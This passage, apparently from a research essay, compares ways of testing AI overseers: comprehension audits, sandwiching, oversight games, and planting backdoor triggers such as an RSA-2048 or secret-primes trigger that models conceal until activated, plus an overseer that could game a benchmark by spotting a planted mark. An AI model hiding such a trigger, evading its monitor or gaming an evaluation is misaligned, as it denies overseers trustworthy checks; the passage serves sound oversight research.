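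The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A failure halts every release that depends on the work, including internal ones, until the team fills the gap in its understanding. A department that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything and has to withdraw its earlier releases.

If a share *f* of all work would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits reveal at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A 99 per cent chance requires 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if one piece in twenty would.

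Nobody has tried the procedure at an AI company yet. It deliberately leaves out the question Hubinger wanted to ask, and staff don't have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because nobody in the industry can. A team could therefore get full marks after training a model that has the RSA-2048 trigger. The audit could still expose a weak overseer indirectly, for example if nobody on the team could say which failures they had tested the overseer on or how they had chosen its alarm threshold.

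### What the testers have to know

Each of these tests compares the overseer with something the testers already know. That largely determines whether the test could catch an overseer that misses failures it can't generate:

| Test | What testers need | Could it catch such an overseer? |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching with experts | People who know more than the model | Only if an expert knows about the failure |
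| Sandwiching with withheld facts | A fact the overseer doesn't have | Yes, if the failure depends on that fact |
| Gap between recognising and explaining | A reliable judge of answers and critiques | Only if the overseer noticed the failure |
| Oversight games | A clear winner | Not if the attacker must supply a working input |
| Disagreement between models | Correct answers, to measure its accuracy | No, because the models agree until the trigger appears |
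| Predicting behaviour | What the model goes on to do | No, because nobody can run the decisive case |
| Comprehension audit | How the team did its work | Only indirectly |

The test with withheld facts is the promising one, and the secret-primes version of a planted failure is an example. That version remains possible even if the model is more capable than every person alive, as long as it can't factor the product of the primes. Sandwiching with experts would have stopped working long before the model became that capable.

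It could also become one of Engels and colleagues' games. Testers would plant such triggers in models of increasing ability and record how often the same overseer describes the trigger correctly. The curve would show roughly where that overseer stops being strong enough, at least for planted triggers of this kind. The set of models would have to include harmless ones that do the same multiplication and comparison.

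Testers would also have to make sure that nothing else reveals the answer. Xu's first benchmark was supposed to contain leaks that no single transcript could reveal, and two leading AI models approved all 40 of its scenarios. A simple count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs where such a comparison made sense. Three of Xu's findings did not hold after the benchmark was corrected. If planting a trigger left a similar mark on a model, such as slightly larger weights, an overseer could get a perfect score by learning to look for that mark, without understanding any trigger.
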